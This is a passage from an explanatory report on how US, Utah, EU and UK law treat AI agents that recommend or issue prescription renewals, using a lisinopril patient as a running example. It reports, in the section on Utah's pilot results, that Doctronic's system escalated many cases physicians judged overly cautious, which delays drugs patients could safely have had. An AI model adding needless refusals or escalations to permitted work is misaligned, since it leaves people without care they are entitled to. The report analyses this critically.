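- Data source: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
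- Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient or other medical information, such as studies and guidelines.
- Professional support: its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Independent review: the professional can review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about an individual patient.

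The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which software the agency intends to regulate. The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can combine an exempt interaction checker with a regulated diagnostic tool.

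Under the data-source criterion, software that turns a laboratory instrument's electrical response into a potassium level is a device because it analyses a signal. The finished result in the EHR, such as 4.0 mmol/L, is medical information, so an agent that reads the lisinopril patient's results would meet this criterion. It would lose the exemption if it also examined her heart tracing for signs of high potassium.

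Repeated measurements are harder to classify. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges that the two lie on a continuum and gives examples instead of a cut-off. Software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps can be exempt, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings is a device.

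### Accepted sources

Under the medical-information criterion, "well-understood and accepted sources" must support the relevance of patient information to care. The FDA means evidence-supported knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely accepts. Its examples include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, textbooks and reference information from government agencies. The American heart failure guideline and the lisinopril label would both qualify. Suppose a company noticed in its own data that patients who request renewals late at night tend to have high potassium. An agent that used the time of the request to assess risk would not meet this standard until published research supported the link.

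Software that recommends how to use a drug can rely on the current version of the drug's FDA-approved label. The FDA wants such software to display its source prominently and give users access to up-to-date information, for example through a link to DailyMed, the official US database of drug labels. Interaction alerts may draw on labels or on other current, peer-reviewed sources. The developer therefore has to choose between the lisinopril label, which recommends "frequent" potassium tests, and the guideline, which gives a schedule.

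### What a clinician must be able to review

For software to meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state who should use it and for which patients, what data it needs, and how the company developed and tested it. The description should use plain language and cover the data behind the algorithm and the results of any validation studies. Trade secrecy doesn't excuse a company from explaining the basis of a recommendation.

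The output itself should show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data, and how the software applied its logic to that patient. Guidelines should carry a date or version. For the lisinopril patient, the doctor would need to see at least that the last potassium test was 14 months ago, that a cardiologist has since added spironolactone, and which guideline makes the test overdue.

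A system with fixed rules can supply much of this by showing the path it took through the guideline. A language model that answers from memory would have more difficulty, because the models that Tan and colleagues tested usually misnamed the guideline. The guidance mentions AI techniques only in general terms and has no separate rules for language models.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion, however well its output is explained, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The FDA also considers software time-critical if it uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure. A routine renewal is not urgent, but if the same agent found a dangerously high potassium result and alerted a doctor to act immediately, that function would probably be a device.

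### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's previous final guidance, from September 2022, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the professional-support criterion, so the agency treated it as a device. The FDA still reads the statute this way, but since January it has not intended to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

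The guidance's examples of software covered by the policy include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that assigns a patient with chronic back pain to one course of care. The policy would not cover the antibiotic software if it also analysed spectroscopy data, or the back pain software if it handled acute injuries.

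Such software is still legally a device. The FDA has said only that it does not plan to act, and it could change its mind. The agency also leaves a large gap by not explaining who decides that only one option is appropriate. Its examples seem looser than the rule. One concerns antibiotics, where doctors often have several reasonable choices. In another, a diagnostic tool may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", a standard that a company could at least test.

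Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA previously considered time-critical software to fail the professional-support criterion, but now considers urgency only under the independent-review criterion. The 29 January version only deleted a leftover reference to the old position. Time-critical software still can't benefit from the new policy, because it fails one of the other criteria.

A third change affects how the FDA decides what counts as medical information. In 2022, it asked whether clinicians would normally discuss the information with each other or with patients. That test is no longer decisive by itself, provided accepted sources support the information's relevance.

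*AI as health care*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, presents the relaxed oversight as support for innovation. But the FDA's reasoning has weak points. The agency justifies its strictness about urgent decisions by automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Its only source for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical systems. That is thin support for a boundary that determines which hospital software the FDA reviews, especially as researchers have since run experiments with doctors. Because the paper is about time-critical systems, it also doesn't show how far doctors defer to software when they have time but are tired or busy. Showing a single recommendation may make automation bias worse, because the doctor has no alternative on the screen to compare it with.

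The FDA should also have sought public comment before deciding to stop enforcing the law for a whole group of products, though this mattered little for the deletion of a phrase. It published drafts in 2017 and 2019 before the 2022 guidance, but the history that Faruq and Deoras give shows no new draft before January 2026. The public can comment on the final guidance at any time, but the agency need not respond until it next revises the document. With an earlier comment period, doctors could at least have pointed out how rarely a patient has just one appropriate option.

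### Four versions of the lisinopril agent

| What the agent does | Likely status | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Shows her doctor the guideline and the overdue test | Not a device | The doctor can check the source and makes the decision |
| Recommends renewal to her doctor | Not a device if it offers several options; a device if it offers one, though the FDA may not enforce | Whether only one option is clinically appropriate |
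| Tells the patient what to do | Device | The user is not a professional |
| Sends the renewal itself | Probably a device | No professional reviews the recommendation before the agent acts |

When the agent only shows the guideline, it closely resembles the FDA's examples of exempt software. One lists treatment options for heart failure patients according to disease stage and guidelines, and another reminds doctors that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test.

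An agent that recommends renewal is harder to classify. With a 14-month-old potassium test, a doctor has several reasonable options, from a full renewal to waiting for a new result. An agent that ranked these options would meet the professional-support criterion, but one that displayed only "renew" would not, and it would be hard to argue that no other option was appropriate. If the patient's tests were recent and normal, the FDA's new policy would be much more likely to cover the same output.

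The exemption does not cover software for patients because Congress limited it to recommendations made to a "health care professional". A doctor who reads "renew lisinopril" can look up the potassium result and knows why it matters, but a patient may not know that she needed a test. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggested in an August 2026 discussion paper that wrong outputs may have more serious consequences when patients receive them, because patients cannot check them. Innolitics, a consultancy for device companies, also reports that the agency would not consider an instruction less directive if it included "talk to your doctor".

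Under separate policies, the FDA does not regulate some low-risk software for patients. Software that advises patients on whether to keep taking a drug that can raise potassium to fatal levels is unlikely to qualify.

An agent that sends the renewal itself gives no professional a recommendation to review. Its maker might instead argue that renewals are administrative and so exempt. That could work for software that only transmits refills a doctor has already authorised, but an agent that decides whether a renewal is safe does more. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's system, which is used in Utah's pilot, as a medical assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". A company that describes its product this way would struggle to argue that it is administrative.

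The agent would still fall outside the exemption if a doctor only checked a sample of renewals afterwards, because the decisions would already have taken effect. It might qualify if a doctor approved each renewal beforehand and the agent did not also advise the patient.

### The dispute over autonomous renewal

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's autonomous prescription renewals meet the definition of a device in FDA guidance. He reported in April that the FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot and that Doctronic said it had not been in contact with the agency. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

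A state can decide who may prescribe within its borders, but it cannot waive federal rules on which products a company may sell. The Act stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or uses a device for a patient, but only if the device is legally marketed.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, makes a similar point about state waivers in *Paper*, a University of Illinois news release about her article with Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Public Citizen quotes the article's conclusion that the Utah chatbot "should probably be considered a device". The tool does not appear to have gone through FDA review. Gerke sees a second federal problem because the Act requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill. She adds that the FDA had taken no enforcement action and might choose not to take any.

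The FDA's August discussion paper comes closest to addressing whether an AI agent that prescribes is a medical device. It ranks example AI functions by risk, and rates autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. That suggests the agency thinks it might regulate prescribing agents as devices. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not explain which functions count as devices.

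Another federal agency, ARPA-H, already assumes in its planning that such agents need FDA authorisation. ARPA-H funds high-risk health research, and the stated aim of its ADVOCATE programme is to develop an FDA-authorised agent for cardiovascular patients, including people with heart failure. The planned system "writes and modifies prescriptions", so it would do more than renew lisinopril.

### Premarket review

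The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most class II devices, the middle group, submit a 510(k) notification to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. If a device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can request De Novo classification. Class III devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

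UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is an example of software that the FDA has cleared to advise patients on medication. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as a class II device on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application.

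The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system. UpDoc's maker submitted software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. The FDA's summary marks clinical studies "not applicable", so the clearance is not evidence that UpDoc improves patients' blood glucose.

Accounts differ on whether UpDoc counts as regulated generative AI. According to McGuireWoods, its maker calls it the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement probably stems from UpDoc's design, which Innolitics describes as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so a language model can talk to the patient while fixed rules set the dose.

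A lisinopril agent could use the same design. The patient's doctor would decide in advance which potassium and kidney test results permit a renewal and how recent they must be, and ordinary code would apply those limits. The company would still need a suitable predicate or a De Novo application, because a system that doses insulin is a doubtful predicate for one that renews heart drugs.

### Duties after authorisation

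A device manufacturer must run a quality system. Since February 2026, the FDA's requirements for that system have followed ISO 13485, an international standard. The manufacturer has to document its design decisions, test changes, control its suppliers and investigate complaints. For an AI agent, the suppliers could include the vendors of the language model and the interaction database.

Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again, generally within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must separately report deaths and serious injuries. If a regulated agent renewed lisinopril without noticing the overdue test and the patient went to hospital with hyperkalaemia, the agent's maker would probably have to report the case. These federal duties don't apply to exempt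 software, so the FDA might never learn of a similar error there.

### Updating a model

A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA when it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for AI products, which developers may want to update every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. The company describes the changes, the tests that each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If it follows the plan, it can release the updates without a new submission. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington.

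UpDoc's plan, for example, provides in advance for a higher maximum configurable dose, new insulin products, added dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, more languages and new ways to enter data. Every update must pass all automated tests, and the insulin calculation must remain deterministic. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. The company must tell users what has changed. The FDA's summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five, none of which covers replacing the language model.

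A plan for the lisinopril agent could cover new drugs, revised guideline thresholds and a newer language model. Each new model might have to process the same test renewals, including patients with old results, missing results and conflicting drug lists. It might also have to escalate every case that the doctors who wrote the test would escalate. Repeating the test would matter because the agents in PhysicianBench were so inconsistent.

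A device manufacturer may not control when its model changes, because the model's vendor can update it. The FDA has asked for views on contracts and technical controls that would help manufacturers detect such updates. Until the FDA sets rules, a manufacturer can protect itself by requiring the vendor to provide a fixed model version and advance notice of any change.

### The FDA's proposals for generative and agentic AI

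The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is its main step on generative AI since the CDS guidance. The agency rates a function's risk by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An agent that sends prescription renewals by itself would rate highest for independence. Its rating for seriousness would depend on the drug, and should be higher for spironolactone than for a mild skin cream.

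The FDA is also considering an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors are tested. The company would first run the finished product, not just the underlying language model, through a large set of test cases. According to Innolitics, these would measure whether the product escalates too rarely or too often, handles kidney-based dosing correctly, and gives consistent answers over repeated runs. Agents would also be assessed on whether they recognise errors from tools and pause for human approval before irreversible actions. A fully autonomous prescription renewal has no such pause, and a pharmacist may dispense the drug before anyone notices a mistake.

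Tests in more realistic settings would follow, such as a "shadow" deployment, in which the agent processes real requests but the people providing care don't see its decisions. A clinic could compare the agent's decisions on hundreds of renewals with the doctors' decisions before letting it send any. Riskier products might need a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start.

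The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, supports it because premarket studies are expensive and each covers only one version of a model. Monitoring can catch failures that no test anticipated, but only after the agent has made decisions about real patients. It would also be slow to reveal rare harms. Detecting a modest rise in serious hyperkalaemia caused by an agent, for example, could take thousands of prescription renewals.

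The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change current policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers for the approaches it discusses. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but asks the FDA to exclude from the framework software that is not legally a device.

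The FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 include AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could still take months or years. For earlier kinds of medical AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

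## Who may prescribe: licensing law and the Utah pilots

UpDoc, the insulin app, leaves prescribing to a clinician, so it does not raise the question of who may prescribe. FDA clearance alone would not determine whether an agent may authorise a renewal itself.

### Why software cannot ordinarily prescribe

Every state bans the practice of medicine without a licence and grants licences only to people who have completed the required education and examinations. Legislatures can allow more professions to prescribe. In recent years Utah has extended prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, according to Doctronic's proposal in the agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Software belongs to none of these professions. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, raises the question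 of whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature expressly includes it. Definitions that depend on a licence only a person can hold probably do exclude it.

Federal law also bars pharmacists from dispensing a prescription drug without an order from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it, according to LegiPlex's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. This rule covers renewals as well as first prescriptions. Strictly, a refill is a further supply that the original prescription already allows, while a renewal needs new authorisation once the refills have run out, but many accounts of the Utah pilots call both "refills".

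The rules for controlled substances, such as opioids and many sedatives, are even tighter. The prescriber normally needs a DEA registration and must be an individual practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. To sign an electronic prescription for one of these drugs, she must prove her identity in two ways, such as with a password and a physical token, and she may not share either. A doctor who gave both to an agent would break the rules even if every prescription was clinically sound.

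### H.R. 238

A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238; U.S. Congress, 2025), would change the federal requirement. It would let an AI system count as a "practitioner" if a state authorised the system to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona sponsored the bill, which dates from 7 January 2025.

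PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists the FDA routes that would qualify. They include the ordinary 510(k) clearance and premarket approval, but also emergency use authorisation under section 564. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence of effectiveness, so a system could in principle become a lawful prescriber before anyone had shown that it works.

Doctronic's system would probably not qualify today. It apparently lacks FDA authorisation, and Utah's agreement not to enforce some of its laws against the company is not a statute that lets AI prescribe. The bill amends only the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so separate rules on controlled substances would still require a human prescriber.

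Modern Action lists the latest action on H.R. 238 as its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill is very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and it will lapse if it doesn't.

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run what other states call a regulatory sandbox. The office can suspend a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

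The signed agreement lets Doctronic's system authorise renewals for Utah residents at pharmacists licensed in Utah. While the company keeps to the terms, the division will not enforce three sets of rules:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, as far as it concerns the system's renewals
- certain telehealth rules, provided the system follows the agreed procedures instead
- the rules on unprofessional conduct, for a clinician who does no more than appear as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or her other providers

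All other law still applies, including federal law and privacy law, and patients keep their right to sue. The company must cover the state's losses from any claim, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

In the signed agreement, Utah promises not to discipline a physician merely because her name is on renewals that she relied on the AI to make. That promise is hard to reconcile with the public answers from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which present the physician's name on every prescription as a guarantee of accountability and describe the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". An injured patient could still sue her, but the professional board would lose part of its usual role.

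The named physician also matters for the federal rule, which Utah has no power to waive. Utah's position is that a licensed practitioner still issues every order, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the system. This is plainly true while a physician reviews each renewal before it goes out. Once that review ends, it depends on whether setting a protocol counts as issuing the order. Doctors do authorise some care in advance, for example when a nurse gives flu vaccines under a standing order to patients the doctor never meets, but the nurse has her own licence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, which makes enforcement less likely for now but does not settle the legal question.

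### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient must first prove her identity to the federal IAL2 standard through an outside service. This stops one person from using several accounts to collect several supplies. The system then compares her name with the one on the photographed pill bottle or label. If it can't match the names or read the prescription, it rejects the request and gives her a technical support address instead of referring her to a physician.

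After the query to Surescripts, the prescription network, the system interviews her. The agreement lists eight things it has to cover:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition the drug is for
3. whether the drug is working
4. new side effects
5. interactions with her other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests
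7. allergies
8. symptoms connected with the drug or the condition

The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers, then approves the renewal or escalates the case. It automatically escalates when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a complication, or when the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not state. The patient can ask for a human physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

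For the 66-year-old woman on lisinopril, the outcome would depend on the sixth item. If she remembers her last blood test was 14 months ago, the system should find that the test is overdue and escalate. If she says her cardiologist handles her blood tests, the agreement gives the system no laboratory result to check this against. Surescripts might show that she also takes spironolactone, but a dispensing history doesn't include her potassium level.

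### Whether the review phases changed

The signed agreement has three phases. Physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

Other accounts differ. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reported as early as 14 January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the same rule, followed by review of a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as review of a 10% sample.

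The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms that the terms changed, at least for the first phase. The whole pilot originally moved to the second phase after 250 prescriptions, but each medication group now moves separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office must also approve each move. It does not say when the terms changed, and it describes the old threshold in prescriptions, although the threshold in the signed text is a number of patients.

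The new rule is stricter overall. Doctronic's formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If the groups follow these classes, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced. But a count of prescriptions can include the same patient several times, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third drug. A group could also reach 250 prescriptions mostly through its most common drugs. For example, cardiovascular renewals might advance after physicians had reviewed mostly lisinopril and amlodipine prescriptions and very few for spironolactone.

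There is no similar confirmation that the second phase shrank to a 10% sample. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's letter to the state medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), still describes a second phase in which clinicians review prescriptions soon after the system issues them. Physicians would check all of the next 1,000 patients under the signed terms, but only about 100 of them under the version in Fierce Healthcare.

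### The first five months

As of August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician had approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, although much of the coverage calls the system autonomous. In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

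These percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into a common one.

| What happened | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, the second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
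| AI escalated and the physician thought this overly cautious | 9 |

About six or seven patients in 100 would therefore have received a renewal that the first physician was not ready to approve. In these cases the physician wanted something else first, such as confirmatory laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The 97% agreement rate is a weak figure because only the cases in which the first physician hesitated went to a second, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician might have objected to some of the approvals too. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah explains the figure by saying that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That may well be right, but to test it, both physicians would need to review the same full set of cases.

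The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise the 91% is. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug or a hospital stay, the physician would usually not know about it either, and would make the same mistake as the AI. The state had started an independent review by August, which will be much more informative if the reviewers can see the patients' medical records.

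Doctronic's proposal to the state had earlier cited a higher figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, though the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The 91% from actual renewals is the better guide, because Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe.

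The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported after about three months that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

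Overly cautious escalations may make a patient wait for a drug she could safely have had. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and is in no hurry to reduce it, which is sensible because a system tuned to approve more would no longer be the one the physicians had reviewed. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, but they do not restart the first phase. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget describes, warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

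### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the recommendation. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because the dose may need changing, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may no longer be working.

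The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role is advisory, and that a physician was approving every renewal. It also reminded the board members that they should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

The physician review is good evidence against the claim that patients were in immediate danger. It does not resolve the board's main objection, which is to renewals without a physician's judgement, because the pilot is meant to lead to such renewals. The board's argument is weaker where it relies on how doctors should handle renewals, because many do less in practice. A system that asks eight sets of questions every time could therefore be more thorough than the care it replaces.

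In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, which now also reviews proposals for new pilots.

### Can a dispensing history replace the record?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the most substantial document in the dispute, considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but the health record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, drug reactions, and a note that a specialist stopped or changed a medicine that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

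The office set out three options. Under option A, the system could renew a drug only after retrieving the record from another provider or after the patient had a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician. Under option B, it would recommend these steps and ask patients who decline why they did so. Option C would change nothing. The office recommended option B.

The office argues that human prescribers often work without the record too. Emergency doctors and telehealth services frequently lack it, and Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Past results also matter most in long-term treatment, which the pilot handles. An emergency refill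 covers the patient only until she reaches her prescriber, whereas the pilot can take the prescriber's place for several renewals.

The office's other main argument is that the full record would add little because the formulary already excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". This is wrong for the patient on lisinopril and spironolactone, because both drugs are on the list and need regular blood tests. The memorandum mentions that kidney results matter for metformin, which is also on the list. For other listed drugs, it proposes requiring current laboratory results on file before patients can keep receiving certain anticoagulants, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It proposes no such check for lisinopril or spironolactone.

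Option A would have protected her better. The office worried that it would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those patients could still have used the free video visit, so the burden would have fallen on people who refused both. Option B lets the patient decide whether the system receives the most important result, and she may not know how important it is.

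The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. The slides for the board list clearer liability terms and better record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state has also removed two drugs from the formulary: flecainide, a treatment for abnormal heart rhythms that the memorandum singled out, and butalbital, the sedative whose legal status in Utah was doubtful.

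### Nolla and the other pilots

Doctronic's system can only continue a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, but Nolla Health's app can start one. In early October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised the app to issue first acne prescriptions to adults, at prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The app uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments, all of which are applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It blocks or escalates patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Although Nolla's task includes a diagnosis, these limits make it safer in one respect than Doctronic's, because a wrongly chosen acne cream is much less likely to kill someone than an unmonitored heart drug.

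ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. In the state's general description of its pilots, review is stricter at the start, when two independent physicians approve each prescription, and looser later, when weekly reviews are followed by monthly audits of at least 10%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

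Nolla raises the same doubts under federal law as Doctronic. Sara Gerke, the law professor who questioned Doctronic's status, asks whether an AI tool can lawfully issue a first prescription. Nolla's use of facial images also makes it harder to argue that it is exempt from device law.

| Company | What the AI may do | Agreement with physicians needed to advance | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
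| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | No figure in the signed agreement | First phase in August 2026; initial term ended in October |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Above 98% in the first phase, above 99% in the second | Authorised for 12 months |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe skin treatments | At least 95% in the state's general description | Authorised until 5 October 2027 |
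| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Set in its own agreement | Not started as of 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Design pelvic floor exercise plans for women | Set in its own agreement | Not started as of 8 October 2026 |

Utah tightened its approach with Legion. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review Legion's first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, as in Doctronic's signed agreement, but Legion must also reach a stated agreement rate at each stage. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of the rate required at Legion's first stage. Legion's system must also hand over any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, and it cannot renew antipsychotics.

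Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in October 2026. The company could ask for an extension, but the state treats that as a new decision, not an automatic renewal. Bruce (2026) still counted Doctronic among the pilots on 9 October in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, but the state's published answers do not show whether the pilot continued after October.

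## European and British law on clinical AI

A company selling the lisinopril agent in Europe would face one body of law for the product and another for the prescriber, as in the United States. The European Union writes the product rules and leaves most of the law on prescribing to its member states. Since leaving the EU, Britain has written both kinds of law itself, although its device law still follows older European rules.

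### How the EU classifies clinical software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, treats software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. In *Snitem* (2017), a case about French prescribing software under the earlier rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The interaction check on lisinopril and spironolactone would therefore be a device in the EU. The MDR has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

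The MDR's Rule 11 then sets the class of the software by the harm that a decision based on it could do.

| Class | What the software informs | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| III | Decisions that may cause death or irreversible harm | A notified body |
| IIb | Decisions that may cause serious deterioration or an operation | A notified body |
| IIa | Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | A notified body |
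| I | None of these | The maker |

A notified body is an independent, often commercial, organisation that a national authority has designated to audit manufacturers and certify their products. Software that monitors physiological processes also falls into class IIa or IIb.

Hyperkalaemia can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 puts the lisinopril agent in class III. Official EU guidance on software is milder, because the class also depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software determines her treatment. Under it, an agent that recommends renewals to a doctor would probably be in class IIa, and an agent that sends them would probably be in class IIb. Either way, the company would need a notified body's certificate.

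### From device class to high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess that device. Software in class IIa or above needs this outside assessment, while class I software generally doesn't. Rule 11, which sets the software's class, therefore largely determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act.

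The two laws use "risk" differently. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that high-risk status under the AI Act does not move a product into a higher device class. A class IIa agent would stay in class IIa but would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

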